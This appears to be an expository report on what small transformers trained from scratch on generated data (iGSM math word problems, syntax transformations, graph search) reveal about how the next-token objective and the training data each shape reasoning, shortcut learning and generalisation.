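# Small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic reasoning data: separating the effect of the next-token objective from the effect of the data

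## Next-token training, and how an experiment separates it from the data

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a single symbol. Most language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the true token more probable. Models trained this way solve many reasoning problems but fail at others, sometimes ones that look easier. A failure could come from the training objective, which concerns only the next token, or from the training text, if a model could predict the examples well without learning the right method. For a commercial model, it is nearly impossible to tell which, because the training text is vast and mostly unpublished.

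Some researchers get around this by training a small network only on problems generated by a program (arithmetic word problems, searches through graphs, questions about invented people). They keep the next-token objective fixed while they change the problems, then test whether the network has learned a general procedure or a shortcut. A general procedure is a computation that gives right answers on all instances of a task up to some size, including kinds absent from training. A shortcut is a simpler rule that fits the training data but fails on other instances of the same task.

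### The network and its loss

Most of the networks are decoder transformers, like the GPT models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) mostly used a 12-layer network of about 100 million parameters, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2. Six-layer networks are also common.

Such a network starts with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token of the input. Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. The attention step adds in a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that the layer computes from the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so the vector at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. After the last layer the network compares this vector, *f*(*x*), with a stored vector *g*(*y*) for each token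 *y* in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Training needs a number that measures how bad these probabilities are. The next-token loss for a sequence of *T* tokens, with θ standing for all the weights, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

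averaged over the training sequences. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, on each digit, and a network that puts all its probability on the right digit has a loss of 0. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Every token in the sequence contributes to the loss in parallel, which makes the objective efficient, as *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) points out.

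During training, the network receives the true tokens before position *t*, even if it predicted some of them wrongly, which is called teacher forcing. When the trained network generates text, the program instead picks a token from the network's output, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In the formal setup of *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026), training checks the network's predictions on true prefixes, while evaluation has the network continue from its own earlier tokens and scores only the last token.

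Small errors can therefore accumulate as the model generates tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, calculate that an error rate of 0.01 per token makes at least one error in 200 tokens more than 86% likely. They also explain that this criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the predictor may still be nearly perfect on true prefixes, and a program that checks each step and backtracks could recover the right answer. Such a program doesn't help when training has produced a poor predictor, which is the failure they demonstrate on a graph task.

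### What the chain rule settles

People sometimes object that a system which emits one token at a time cannot represent anything that takes planning. The chain rule of probability disposes of that version of the objection. For any distribution *P* over sequences,

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

However much foresight went into the texts, their distribution factors into next-token distributions. A predictor that outputs exactly those factors reproduces the whole distribution when sampled one token at a time. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) states this formally: every predictor induces a distribution over sequences, and every distribution comes from some predictor. But a real network has a fixed size, and according to *All or None* (2024), the known approximation theorems for models of the form above require vectors of large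 enough dimension.

The argument so far concerns only whether a suitable predictor exists. Training must still find it from a finite sample by gradient descent. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists three conditions under which one can expect a network's predictions to converge to the true next-token distribution: enough data, an expressive enough architecture, and effective optimisation. The chain rule bears only on expressiveness. Even if some weights solve the task, gradient descent may never reach them, or the sample may not favour them over others.

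Even a large training set can have too few examples for next-token training to succeed. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to output the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd). When few training examples included worked steps (intermediate results written out before the answer), next-token training alone did not produce a general solution even with about ten million samples. The networks had enough capacity, and the paper attributes the failure to the number of samples such a mixture requires. Theorists also distinguish between whether a solution exists and whether training can find it. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) uses "realizable" to mean that the class contains a perfect predictor and "learnable" to mean that some algorithm finds a good one with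 high probability.

A finite sample also contains regularities that hold only in the sample. In the TinyStories experiments of *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), a longer context lowered the training loss and, over most of the range, the test loss, but widened the gap between them.

### When two rules have the same loss

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. They define a shortcut as a rule that passes tests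 drawn from the same generator as the training data (in-distribution tests) but fails tests drawn from a deliberately different one (out-of-distribution tests).

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give another reason why training might produce such a rule. They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to accept strings made of some zeros followed by equally many ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are positive. A list of those two strings fits the data perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that counts, but it rejects 000111. If the list is shorter, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data will pick the list. Gradient descent does not literally work this way,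 but the idealisation is useful.

Whether the next-token objective can separate two rules depends on the data. In addition modulo 10, for example, each training item consists of digits *a* and *b* and the last digit of their sum. If *b* is always 0, copying *a* and adding *a* to *b* give the same answer on every item, so both rules have zero loss. The objective cannot separate them, and neither can a test set from the same generator, however large.

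Now let 5% of items have a *b* drawn evenly from 1 to 9. A predictor that ignores *b* can do no better than put probability 0.95 on *a* and split the remaining 0.05 equally among the other nine digits. Its average loss on the answer is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95 \;-\; 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{9} \;\approx\; 0.049 + 0.260 \;\approx\; 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

Adding still has a loss of zero. Nobody has touched the objective, and it now favours addition by 0.31 nats per answer.

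Even when training favours a rule, the network may not learn it. A sample of 1,000 items from this generator contains about 50 with a nonzero *b*, which cover only about 38 of the 90 possible pairs. A network that memorised those pairs and copied *a* everywhere else would have zero training loss, as would a network that adds. Training loss again doesn't distinguish the two, so more data or a preference for simpler rules would have to break the tie.

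### Four comparisons

The experimental design fits in a two-by-two table. After a network fails at some task, researchers train a new one from random weights.

| | Data kept | Data changed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective kept | Any difference is chance: the random starting weights and the order of examples. This gives the baseline. | If the new network succeeds, the objective did not make success impossible. |
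| Objective changed | If the new network succeeds, the objective mattered for that data. | A success cannot go to the credit of either change alone. |

The distinction between objective and data is partly a convention. In this report, the next-token objective is to maximise the log-probability of each token given the true tokens before it. Under this definition, writing an answer backwards changes the data, while replacing the true earlier tokens with blanks changes the objective.

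Researchers have filled three of the cells using a task from linguistics, in which a network turns statements into questions, such as *My walrus does move* into *Does my walrus move?* Both a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb to the front) and a hierarchical rule (move the auxiliary of the main clause) produce this question. The rules give different results for *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, where the linear rule yields the ungrammatical *Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?* Researchers train the network on statement-question pairs that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the rules give different questions.

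Results still vary a good deal between random seeds when the objective and data stay the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 seeds for each configuration of this task, and the scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. This affects how to interpret every other cell, because if half of all seeds succeed, a change that does nothing will still appear to turn failure into success in a quarter of comparisons between one run before it and one run after.

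*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) kept the objective fixed and changed the training sentences, and this changed the rule that networks learned. They learned the hierarchical rule when a high share of the sentences had clauses embedded in the middle, and the linear rule when the sentences were simpler and right-branching. When sentence structure varied too little, the networks memorised the data.

For the remaining comparison, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, kept the data fixed and trained six-layer transformers with five objectives on tasks of this kind. Only the full next-token loss led consistently to the hierarchical rule. One alternative differed from it very little, using the same kind of decoder and the same mask but no loss on the tokens of the input sentence. In their 21-token example, that leaves 10 terms of the sum. Their sequence-to-sequence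 objective is a less clean comparison because it used a different architecture. Training time also needs to be held constant, because in earlier work they describe, the hierarchical rule emerged only long after training accuracy had reached 100%.

The objective and the data can both matter for the same task. If changing the data fixes a failure, the objective may still have contributed to it, because a model trained with another objective might have learned the task from the original data. The same reasoning applies when changing the objective fixes the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the failure on their graph task by reversing the answers and, in some settings, by changing the objective, so the failure depended on the combination of objective and data. An unsuccessful fix is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since some untried dataset or objective might still work.

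Much practical training changes both the objective and the data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) gave a network next-token training on problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that the network generates itself. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations extended the range of problems the network could solve. Because the reward and the harder problems were introduced together, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the reward method fixed, and this showed that difficulty mattered.

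### Tests for a general procedure

A shortcut passes in-distribution tests by definition, so other tests are needed to detect it. The mildest of these holds back some templates from training. A template is what remains of a solution after the numbers and names are removed. Ye and colleagues computed a number, called a hash value, from each problem's template. They trained on problems in one range of values and tested on the rest, so no test problem shared its template with a training problem. This rules out memorised templates, but not a shortcut that works for everything the generator produces.

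Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, with worked steps of up to 595 tokens, then tested them on longer traces. Accuracy was at least 99.6% within the training limit, 24.5% on traces 1.25 to 1.5 times as long, and 14.2% on those 1.5 to 2 times as long. Networks that learned from the same traces but read each subproblem in isolation stayed above 99% over both longer ranges. Their accuracy fell to 76.4% on traces more than five times the limit, where some single subproblems were longer than any in training. A drop on long problems can therefore come from a shortcut or from unfamiliar length, and a comparison like this one is needed to distinguish them.

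A different generator can keep problem size the same and change something else. Ye and colleagues kept a finished problem but asked for a different quantity in it, which greatly changes the distribution of solutions. Zhang and colleagues kept the arithmetic but changed the setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They also counted an answer as correct only if the steps behind it were correct. Their software parses the written solution into a graph of quantities and compares each quantity with the graph that generated the problem.

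The last kind of test examines the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to detect whether they encode a given fact, such as which quantities the answer will need. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ahuja and colleagues instead pruned attention heads from the trained network to see what the remaining parts could do. They found one subnetwork that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule, and the two coexisted throughout training. A network may therefore learn both a shortcut and a general procedure, with its behaviour depending on which one dominates.

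### Why training starts from random weights

None of these tests means much if the test material was already in the network's training data. Ye and colleagues use GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school mathematics problems, as an example. Its questions, or near copies with different numbers, may well be in the web text used to pretrain models, so a model could answer correctly from memory. GSM8K's training set of 7,500 problems is also far too small to train a network from scratch. A program that generates problems solves both difficulties and also supplies the correct intermediate steps for every problem.

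Prior training can also bias a network towards one rule before the experiment begins. Ahuja and colleagues avoided it because a model already trained on English may favour hierarchical grammar for that reason alone. *LECAT* (2026) first experiments on openly available pretrained models, whose mixed training text could have confounded the results. It then trains a randomly initialised GPT-2 of 68 million parameters, adding statements about invented categories ("valins" are poor, "pezzdens" are fast) to the training text at a controlled rate.

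The drawback is that the models are small. The computing budget limited the size of the *LECAT* network, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings carry over directly to models such as GPT-4.

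## Grade-school math problems made by a generator

Ye and colleagues trained their networks on the output of iGSM, their program for generating an unlimited supply of word problems in the style of GSM8K. With ordinary next-token training, a 12-layer network learned to solve nearly all new problems of the lengths it had trained on, and many longer ones. The next-token objective therefore does not rule out multi-step reasoning. It is harder to tell what else the network needed to succeed, because the program also generated the solutions, in a very particular form.

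### How the program writes a problem

The program draws on four hierarchies that Ye and colleagues prepared in advance. One runs from districts through supermarkets and products to ingredients, and another from ecosystems through creatures and organs to cells. Each hierarchy has four layers of about 100 items each. For each problem, the program picks two to four neighbouring layers and a few items from each, then links items to items in the layer below. These links form a structure graph, which determines which items can contain which others. In one problem, salt marshes may contain manatees, and manatees may have salivary glands.

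Each link stands for a quantity that the problem text can define, such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The graph also implies totals that the text never defines, such as the total number of organs in each manatee. To compute such a total, the network must add up the right items, so it must have learned that salivary glands are organs. No single problem contains that information, so the network can only learn it from many problems.

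The program then builds a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity whose calculation uses it. It works backwards from the quantity to be found, adding the quantities needed to calculate it and the arrows between them, until the calculation takes exactly the chosen number of operations. After that, it adds quantities that the answer does not need. Each quantity defined in the text has at most four inputs, one of which may be a random number from 0 to 22.

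To turn the graph into text, the program writes one sentence for each defined quantity and shuffles the sentences, so their order gives no clue to the order of calculation. The question comes last in one version of the data and first in another. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. Ye and colleagues wanted any failure to come from reasoning rather than arithmetic, and this modulus helps because even a small network can memorise the multiplication table for 23 numbers. If the problem text gives nothing to add up for a total, that total counts as zero.

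Each sentence of the solution names one quantity, gives it a random letter, and computes it from letters introduced in earlier sentences. The solution includes exactly the quantities needed to find the answer.

### A short problem, worked through

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated and extended the study, and they print a short example. Its sentences have the stilted form "The number of each Manatee's Ileum equals 18." (The ileum is part of the intestine.) In plainer English, the problem is:

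- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- How many organs are there in each salt marsh?

The solution has five steps:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee, *w* | given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh, *A* | 3 + *w* = 21 | 21 |
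| Salivary glands per manatee, *Q* | *A* | 21 |
| Organs per manatee, *m* | *Q* + *w* = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh, *z* | *A* × *m* = 336 | 14 |

The last two calculations appear nowhere in the problem text and follow only from the hierarchy. The walruses never enter the solution.

The walruses still matter for training because the problem states both the number of ilea and the number of walruses, so two quantities are ready before the first step. A predictor that tracked which quantities were ready, but not which were necessary, would split its probability evenly between them and incur a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, on the choice. Since the training solution always begins with a necessary quantity, the next-token loss rewards a network for working out what the question requires before it writes anything. This reward would disappear if the solutions computed every quantity in random order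 instead of only the necessary ones.

### Training and test problems

Medium problems define up to 20 quantities in their text and hard problems up to 28. Training covered medium problems with at most 15 operations and hard ones with at most 21. The tests included longer problems, with 20 to 23 operations for medium and 28 to 32 for hard. For each training problem, the program drew two random numbers and used the smaller as the number of operations. This made easy problems more common, which helped the networks learn, but it also meant that only about one medium training problem in 225 had the full 15 operations.

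The networks always had enough new examples to train on. Training on medium problems took 100,000 updates, each on 512 fresh windows of 768 tokens, or about 39 billion tokens in total. Ye and colleagues did not study how few examples would have been enough.

To keep test templates out of training, the training set used only problems whose templates had hash values from 0 to 16, and the test set used those with values from 17 to 22. The paper estimates that there are at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for hard ones with 21. A network with about 100 million parameters could not store that many templates.

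Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, calls the dataset extraordinarily uniform. Every sentence follows the same pattern, the problems make no sense as descriptions of the world, and 7 billion templates for 15 operations amount to only four or five options per operation. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to know how language models handle real word problems. It matters less for the claim about memorisation, which requires only that the templates outnumber what the network can store and that the test templates are new, although uniform sentences do make the task easier.

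### Accuracy on longer problems

The table shows the percentage of medium problems the 12-layer network solved in the original study and in the run Puduppully and colleagues used for their main results.

| Number of operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, answer and steps correct | 99.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
| Replication, answer correct and steps valid | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
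| Replication, answer correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 58.0 |

The two studies agree on problems of the lengths seen in training. On longer problems, the replication by Puduppully and colleagues scored well below the original study, although it followed the same recipe. A second run answered 47.3% of the 23-operation problems correctly, ten points below the first, and doubling the training time raised the first run's score only to 58.5%. The models can solve some problems longer than those they were trained on, since always answering zero would score only about 15%. The extent of this ability is uncertain, and a single run is not enough to estimate it reliably.

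Hard problems show the same gradual decline. In the original study's comparison of network sizes, the 12-layer network solved 99.5% of problems with 21 operations and 84.3% with 32, taking the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text. (GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a simplified version from about ten operations up.)

A correct answer also becomes weaker evidence of correct steps as problems get longer. In the replication, 0.5% of correct answers to 15-operation problems followed invalid steps, compared with 31.6% for 23-operation problems. In just over half of the 23-operation solutions with correct answers but invalid steps, the checker found the error only by comparing the solution with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was often still correct because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, or because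 the solution later multiplied it by zero. Ye and colleagues avoided this source of error by checking the steps as well as the answer.

Davis objects that the longer problems are "out of distribution" only in their number of sentences. That is true of the tests in the table. The re-asked problems are a different kind of test because they keep the text and change the question.

### Solutions without unnecessary steps

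Ye and colleagues found that their network almost never solved these problems by computing everything it could until it reached the answer. On the ordinary medium tests, its correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unnecessary operations, even at lengths absent from training. Davis, who rejects most of the study's claims, accepts this one and finds it rather interesting.

However, the ordinary test problems offer few chances to include an unnecessary quantity. Puduppully and colleagues found that half of the 20-operation problems contain no irrelevant sentences. They therefore built larger problems, typically with 6 to 11 irrelevant sentences. The share of correct solutions that included an unnecessary quantity stayed low, at 0.4% for 10 operations and 1.3% for 20.

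They also suspected that the network might not need to read the question. By their account, every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the dependency graph, on which nothing else depends. A network could learn to compute towards that quantity and would appear to select what the question requires. This account is slightly too strong, because in an example that Ye and colleagues print, an irrelevant quantity (the number of dance studios at one school) depends on the quantity the question asks for. But the program does build each problem around a calculation that ends at the quantity asked for, so the problem text alone reveals a good deal about what the question will be.

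Re-asked problems break this link because the new question is about a randomly chosen quantity. In the original study, the average number of unnecessary quantities per correct solution rose to about 0.1 on medium problems with 15 or more operations, and to between 0.34 and 0.44 on hard problems with 21 or more. In the replication, the share of correct solutions with at least one unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems generated with 20 operations. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the path to the original end point, although quantities on that path made up only 18% to 28% of those available.

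Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality fails on re-asked problems and that the standard test cannot distinguish it from planning. They are right about the standard test, but a network that always computed towards the original end point would get most re-asked problems wrong or include unnecessary steps. Their network answered 86.9% of re-asked 20-operation problems correctly, and 96.3% of those solutions contained no unnecessary steps. The question evidently controls most of what the network writes, with a small bias towards the calculation that would have been required in the training data.

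### What the probes detect

Ye and colleagues used six probes to find out what the network computes internally. For any quantity A, and in one case a second quantity B, the probes test:

- whether the answer requires A
- whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities
- whether the solution has already computed A
- the value of A, if the solution has computed it
- whether A is ready, meaning that all its inputs are available
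- whether A is both ready and necessary

These properties concern quantities with long English names, so each probe's input has to identify the quantity in question. Ye and colleagues cut the text at a chosen point, appended the name of A between two new marker tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's vector at the closing marker. They froze the network's weights, apart from a small adjustment to the input vectors that let it handle the new format.

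To check whether the classifier and the adjustment had learned the task by themselves, Ye and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network with random weights, and the trained network gave much better results. They also reported accuracy separately for true and false cases, because a probe that always outputs "no" would be right 83% of the time about dependence and 92% of the time about whether a quantity is ready and necessary.

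Just before the first step of the solution, the probe identified necessary quantities with 99.8% accuracy on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network plans the whole solution before writing any of it. Davis replies that this adds nothing, because it follows from the fact that the network writes minimal solutions. But to write a minimal solution, a network only has to find one ready and necessary quantity at a time, while the probe covers the whole set before the first step.

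In the probe's input, the name of A comes after the question, and the frozen layers process it like any other text. The result therefore shows that the trained network can determine whether A is necessary before it writes any of the solution, but not that it had already identified the necessary quantities before the name appeared.

The probes also revealed many mistakes in advance. On re-asked problems, the necessity probe was wrong about only 4% to 10% of all quantities. Among quantities that the network went on to compute unnecessarily, the probe had wrongly marked 51% to 68% as necessary on medium problems and 76% to 83% on hard ones. Since this probe is applied to the text before the first step, these mistakes do not come from the random choice of later tokens.

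Outright errors were less predictable. Ye and colleagues found the first wrong quantity in each failed solution and checked the probes at the end of the preceding sentence. When the question came last, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as ready and necessary in 48% to 59% of cases, compared with an overall error rate below 2%. About half of the errors were therefore detectable one sentence ahead. Ye and colleagues then tried adding mistakes and their corrections to the training text.

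### Dependencies that the answer does not need

Before the network had seen the question, the dependence probe predicted which quantities depended on which with about 99% accuracy, even for quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues point out that one can solve every training problem without this information and that no training solution contains it. Their most ambitious claim is that this may be the first evidence of a language model learning useful skills beyond those needed to fit its training data.

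Davis answers that they have misidentified the task. The network learns to predict the next token, not to solve problems, and dependencies probably help with prediction. He does not work out how, but judging by the generator, they could help in at least three ways.

The loss also includes the problem text. Dependencies between quantities are never circular, so if B depends on A, the sentence that defines A cannot mention B. Say this sentence has one input, and ten names are equally likely judging by surface statistics alone, but four of them belong to quantities that already depend on A. A predictor that rules out those four lowers its loss on the name by ln(10/6), or about 0.51 nats.

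When the question comes last, the network has to predict its text too. The program builds a calculation and uses its end point as the quantity to find, so quantities that depend on many others are more likely to appear in the question. If the dependencies narrowed twelve equally likely candidates to three, the loss from predicting the quantity would fall by ln 4, about 1.39 nats.

The largest benefit probably comes when the network writes the solution. When the question comes last, the first step of the solution follows almost immediately, so the network has only a limited number of layers in which to trace a chain of dependencies back from the question. If the vectors at earlier positions already encode the dependencies, later positions can look them up through attention. Training encourages this early encoding, because the error on the first step also changes how the network processes the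 earlier text.

Computing dependencies early can therefore lower the loss when the question comes last. The objective may have rewarded this method, even though Ye and colleagues are right that another could fit the data. Their result is therefore weak evidence that networks learn skills that training does not reward.

Putting the question first at least partly removes two of these benefits. The network no longer has to predict the question from the problem, and it can use the question as it processes each sentence. Yet for pairs where A was irrelevant and depended on B, the probe still gave the right answer in about 98% of medium cases and 99% of hard ones. Preparing for an unknown question is therefore not the only reason the network encodes dependencies.

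Even then, training still rewards the network for computing the dependencies, because they help it predict the problem text. The sentences are also in random order, so the network cannot immediately identify which ones matter. If the question asks for A and an early sentence defines C from D, that dependency is irrelevant unless a later sentence makes A depend on C. A stricter test would leave the problem text out of the loss, put the question first, and order the sentences so that the network could identify each irrelevant one as it appeared. If the probe still found dependencies among irrelevant quantities, the claim would be much stronger.

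### Depth against width

Ye and colleagues also varied the network's depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of entries in each token's vector). Their introduction compares a 16-layer network of width 576 with a 4-layer network of width 1,920 that has about twice as many parameters. In their list of architectures, the 16-layer network has a width of 640 and the 20-layer one has a width of 576, but the comparison has the same result with either network. The table shows the percentage of hard problems solved when the question comes last. All the networks except the 4-layer one are similar in size.

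| Layers | Width | 21 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 27.3 |
| 8 | 960 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 84.3 |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8 | 97.0 | 87.4 |

Most of the improvement comes between 4 and 8 layers. Further layers add a few points on the longest problems, but the 20-layer network does no better on them than the 16-layer one. The figures are the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text, so small differences between rows mean little.

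Putting the question first raised the 4-layer network's accuracy from 46.3% to 74.5% on 28-operation problems and from 27.3% to 53.2% on 32-operation problems. The 12-layer network gained almost nothing. This fits the idea that a late question leaves the layers with a lot of tracing to do at once, while an early question lets a shallow network do some of it as it reads the problem. The order of the text is a property of the data, so the effect of depth depends partly on how the experimenter writes the problems.

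Probes at different layers support this explanation. Ye and colleagues grouped necessary quantities by their distance from the question in the dependency graph, from one step to eight. Probes on early layers identified the quantities close to the question, but only probes on later layers did well on distant ones. The network appears to trace dependencies outwards from the question as the text passes through its layers.

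Tracing can still take fewer layers than steps. Once every position holds a link to its neighbour, the next layer can join pairs of links into links of length two, and the layer after that can join those into links of length four. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that, above a minimum depth, each extra layer doubles the distance the network can check before it writes a move.

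Trained networks may fall short of what theory allows. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a 3-layer transformer to follow chains of symbols and output the symbol a fixed number of steps along. The network solved every 3-step problem, 46.1% of 4-step problems and 25.1% of 5-step problems. The theory had predicted that four steps would be possible only when the links came in a favourable order.

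Ye and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own result, and add that how much depth the network needs depends on the training text. If the solutions also spelled out the backward reasoning (to find X, first find Y), the network would have less to compute internally and could solve the problems with fewer layers.

### What the clean solutions contribute

Every solution in the original training data is correct and has no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues tested how much this matters by retraining the 12-layer network on medium problems with altered solutions. The objective and the problems stayed the same, so any difference larger than the variation between runs comes from the solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

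| Solutions in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Correct, computing every quantity | 86.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from a different problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

On long problems, the network trained with solutions from a different problem scored close to the 15% it would get by always answering zero. It still answered 82% of problems correctly across the training range, because most of those problems are short. It solved almost all problems of up to four operations without help from the steps it wrote, as did a network trained on answers alone. For long problems, the training text has to include steps that carry out part of the calculation.

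Those steps do not have to form a valid solution. When the program scrambled the words in the first tenth of the sentences, the network learned to begin every solution with scrambled words. None of its solutions passed the checker, but its accuracy did not fall. The opening sentences often just copy numbers from the problem, which the network can probably do without writing them down properly. Scrambling 30% of the sentences hurt accuracy far more.

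Training the network on minimal solutions made its own solutions minimal far more often. After this training, 99.9% of its solutions to 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantity. After training on solutions that computed everything, the figure was 40.2%, and nearly all of those solutions were for problems that had no unnecessary quantities. Ye and colleagues were right that the network had to find the necessary quantities to imitate minimal solutions, but it showed no tendency to be selective when trained without them.

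The network trained on minimal solutions gave better answers at 15 operations, but the one trained to compute everything scored higher at 23 operations, with 68.7% and 67.0% in two runs against 58.0% and 47.3%. Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of about ten points at this length as noise, so the advantage is only suggestive. If it is real, it may arise because solutions that compute everything are longer, so the network has already been trained to write more steps than a minimal 15-operation solution contains. Training on minimal and complete solutions of matched length would test this explanation.

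## Graph search: the same network on different mixes of graphs

Before a network can write the first step of an iGSM solution, it has to trace the question back through a graph of quantities. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) removed the arithmetic and most of the text and trained small transformers on the search alone. They kept the network and the loss the same and changed how a program generated the training graphs. When trained on one kind of graph, the network failed on problems that needed more than a few steps of search, but when trained on another kind, it solved nearly all of them. Even with the better graphs, training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and neither using larger networks nor having the network write out its steps removed the difficulty.

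### The task and its lookahead

A directed graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, and it is acyclic if no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Each problem consists of a directed acyclic graph, a start node and a goal node, with at least one path from the start to the goal. The network has to output the next node on such a path. The arrows are listed in random order and the nodes are numbered randomly, so neither the order nor the numbers reveal the answer.

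Saparov and colleagues illustrate the task with an equivalent problem in English. Alice is a mammal, and the network has to take the first step towards proving that she can shiver. The rules form a graph with five arrows:

- mammal → warm-blooded
- warm-blooded → can shiver
- mammal → has fur
- has fur → sheds
- bird → warm-blooded

The answer is "warm-blooded". Two arrows leave "mammal", so a network that finds the neighbours of the start and picks one at random is right half the time. To do better, it has to look further ahead. Saparov and colleagues measure how much further with the lookahead,

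$$L = \min\big\{\,|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\,\big\}$$

where *P* is the path from the start to the goal, the *S<sub>i</sub>* are the paths from the start that share no later node with *P*, and the bars count steps. The formula reflects two ways to settle the choice. The network can search until it finds the goal, which takes |*P*| steps, or it can follow the wrong branches until they have all run out, which takes as many steps as the longest of them. The lookahead is the smaller number.

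For Alice, *P* takes two steps, from "mammal" through "warm-blooded" to "can shiver". The only other path out of "mammal" also takes two steps, through "has fur" to "sheds", so the lookahead is min{2, 2} = 2. Without the arrow from "has fur" to "sheds", the lookahead would be 1, because "has fur" would be a dead end and the network could reject it without finding the goal. The arrow from "bird" doesn't affect the lookahead because it isn't on any path from the start.

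### Three ways to generate graphs

The naive generator is based on a standard method for generating random graphs. It lines up a random number of nodes and picks each node's parents from the nodes to its left. A node gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. The generator then picks a start and a goal at random, and tries again if no path connects them.

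Graphs like these seldom require much search. Saparov and colleagues generated ten million of them with 41 nodes and found that the lookahead was typically 1 or 2. Larger values were exponentially rarer, and values above 6 almost never occurred. One reason is that random paths are short. A node's random parent lies, on average, about halfway back to the start of the line, and a chain of random parents gets from the 41st node to the first in about four jumps on average. A long lookahead also requires a second route from the start that is just as long and never joins the first, and extra parents make the two more likely to join.

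The star generator builds a path-star graph, which has several separate spokes of equal length. It puts the start node at the centre and the goal at the end of one spoke, so the lookahead is the length of a spoke. It samples both the number of spokes and their length uniformly.

The balanced generator builds each graph to require a chosen lookahead *L*. It makes a chain of *L* steps from the start to the goal, then adds one or more wrong branches of *L* or *L* + 1 steps. In a graph of 41 nodes, *L* can be at most 20, since the start node and two chains of 20 use all the nodes. Training draws *L* uniformly from the permitted range, so long searches are as common as short ones.

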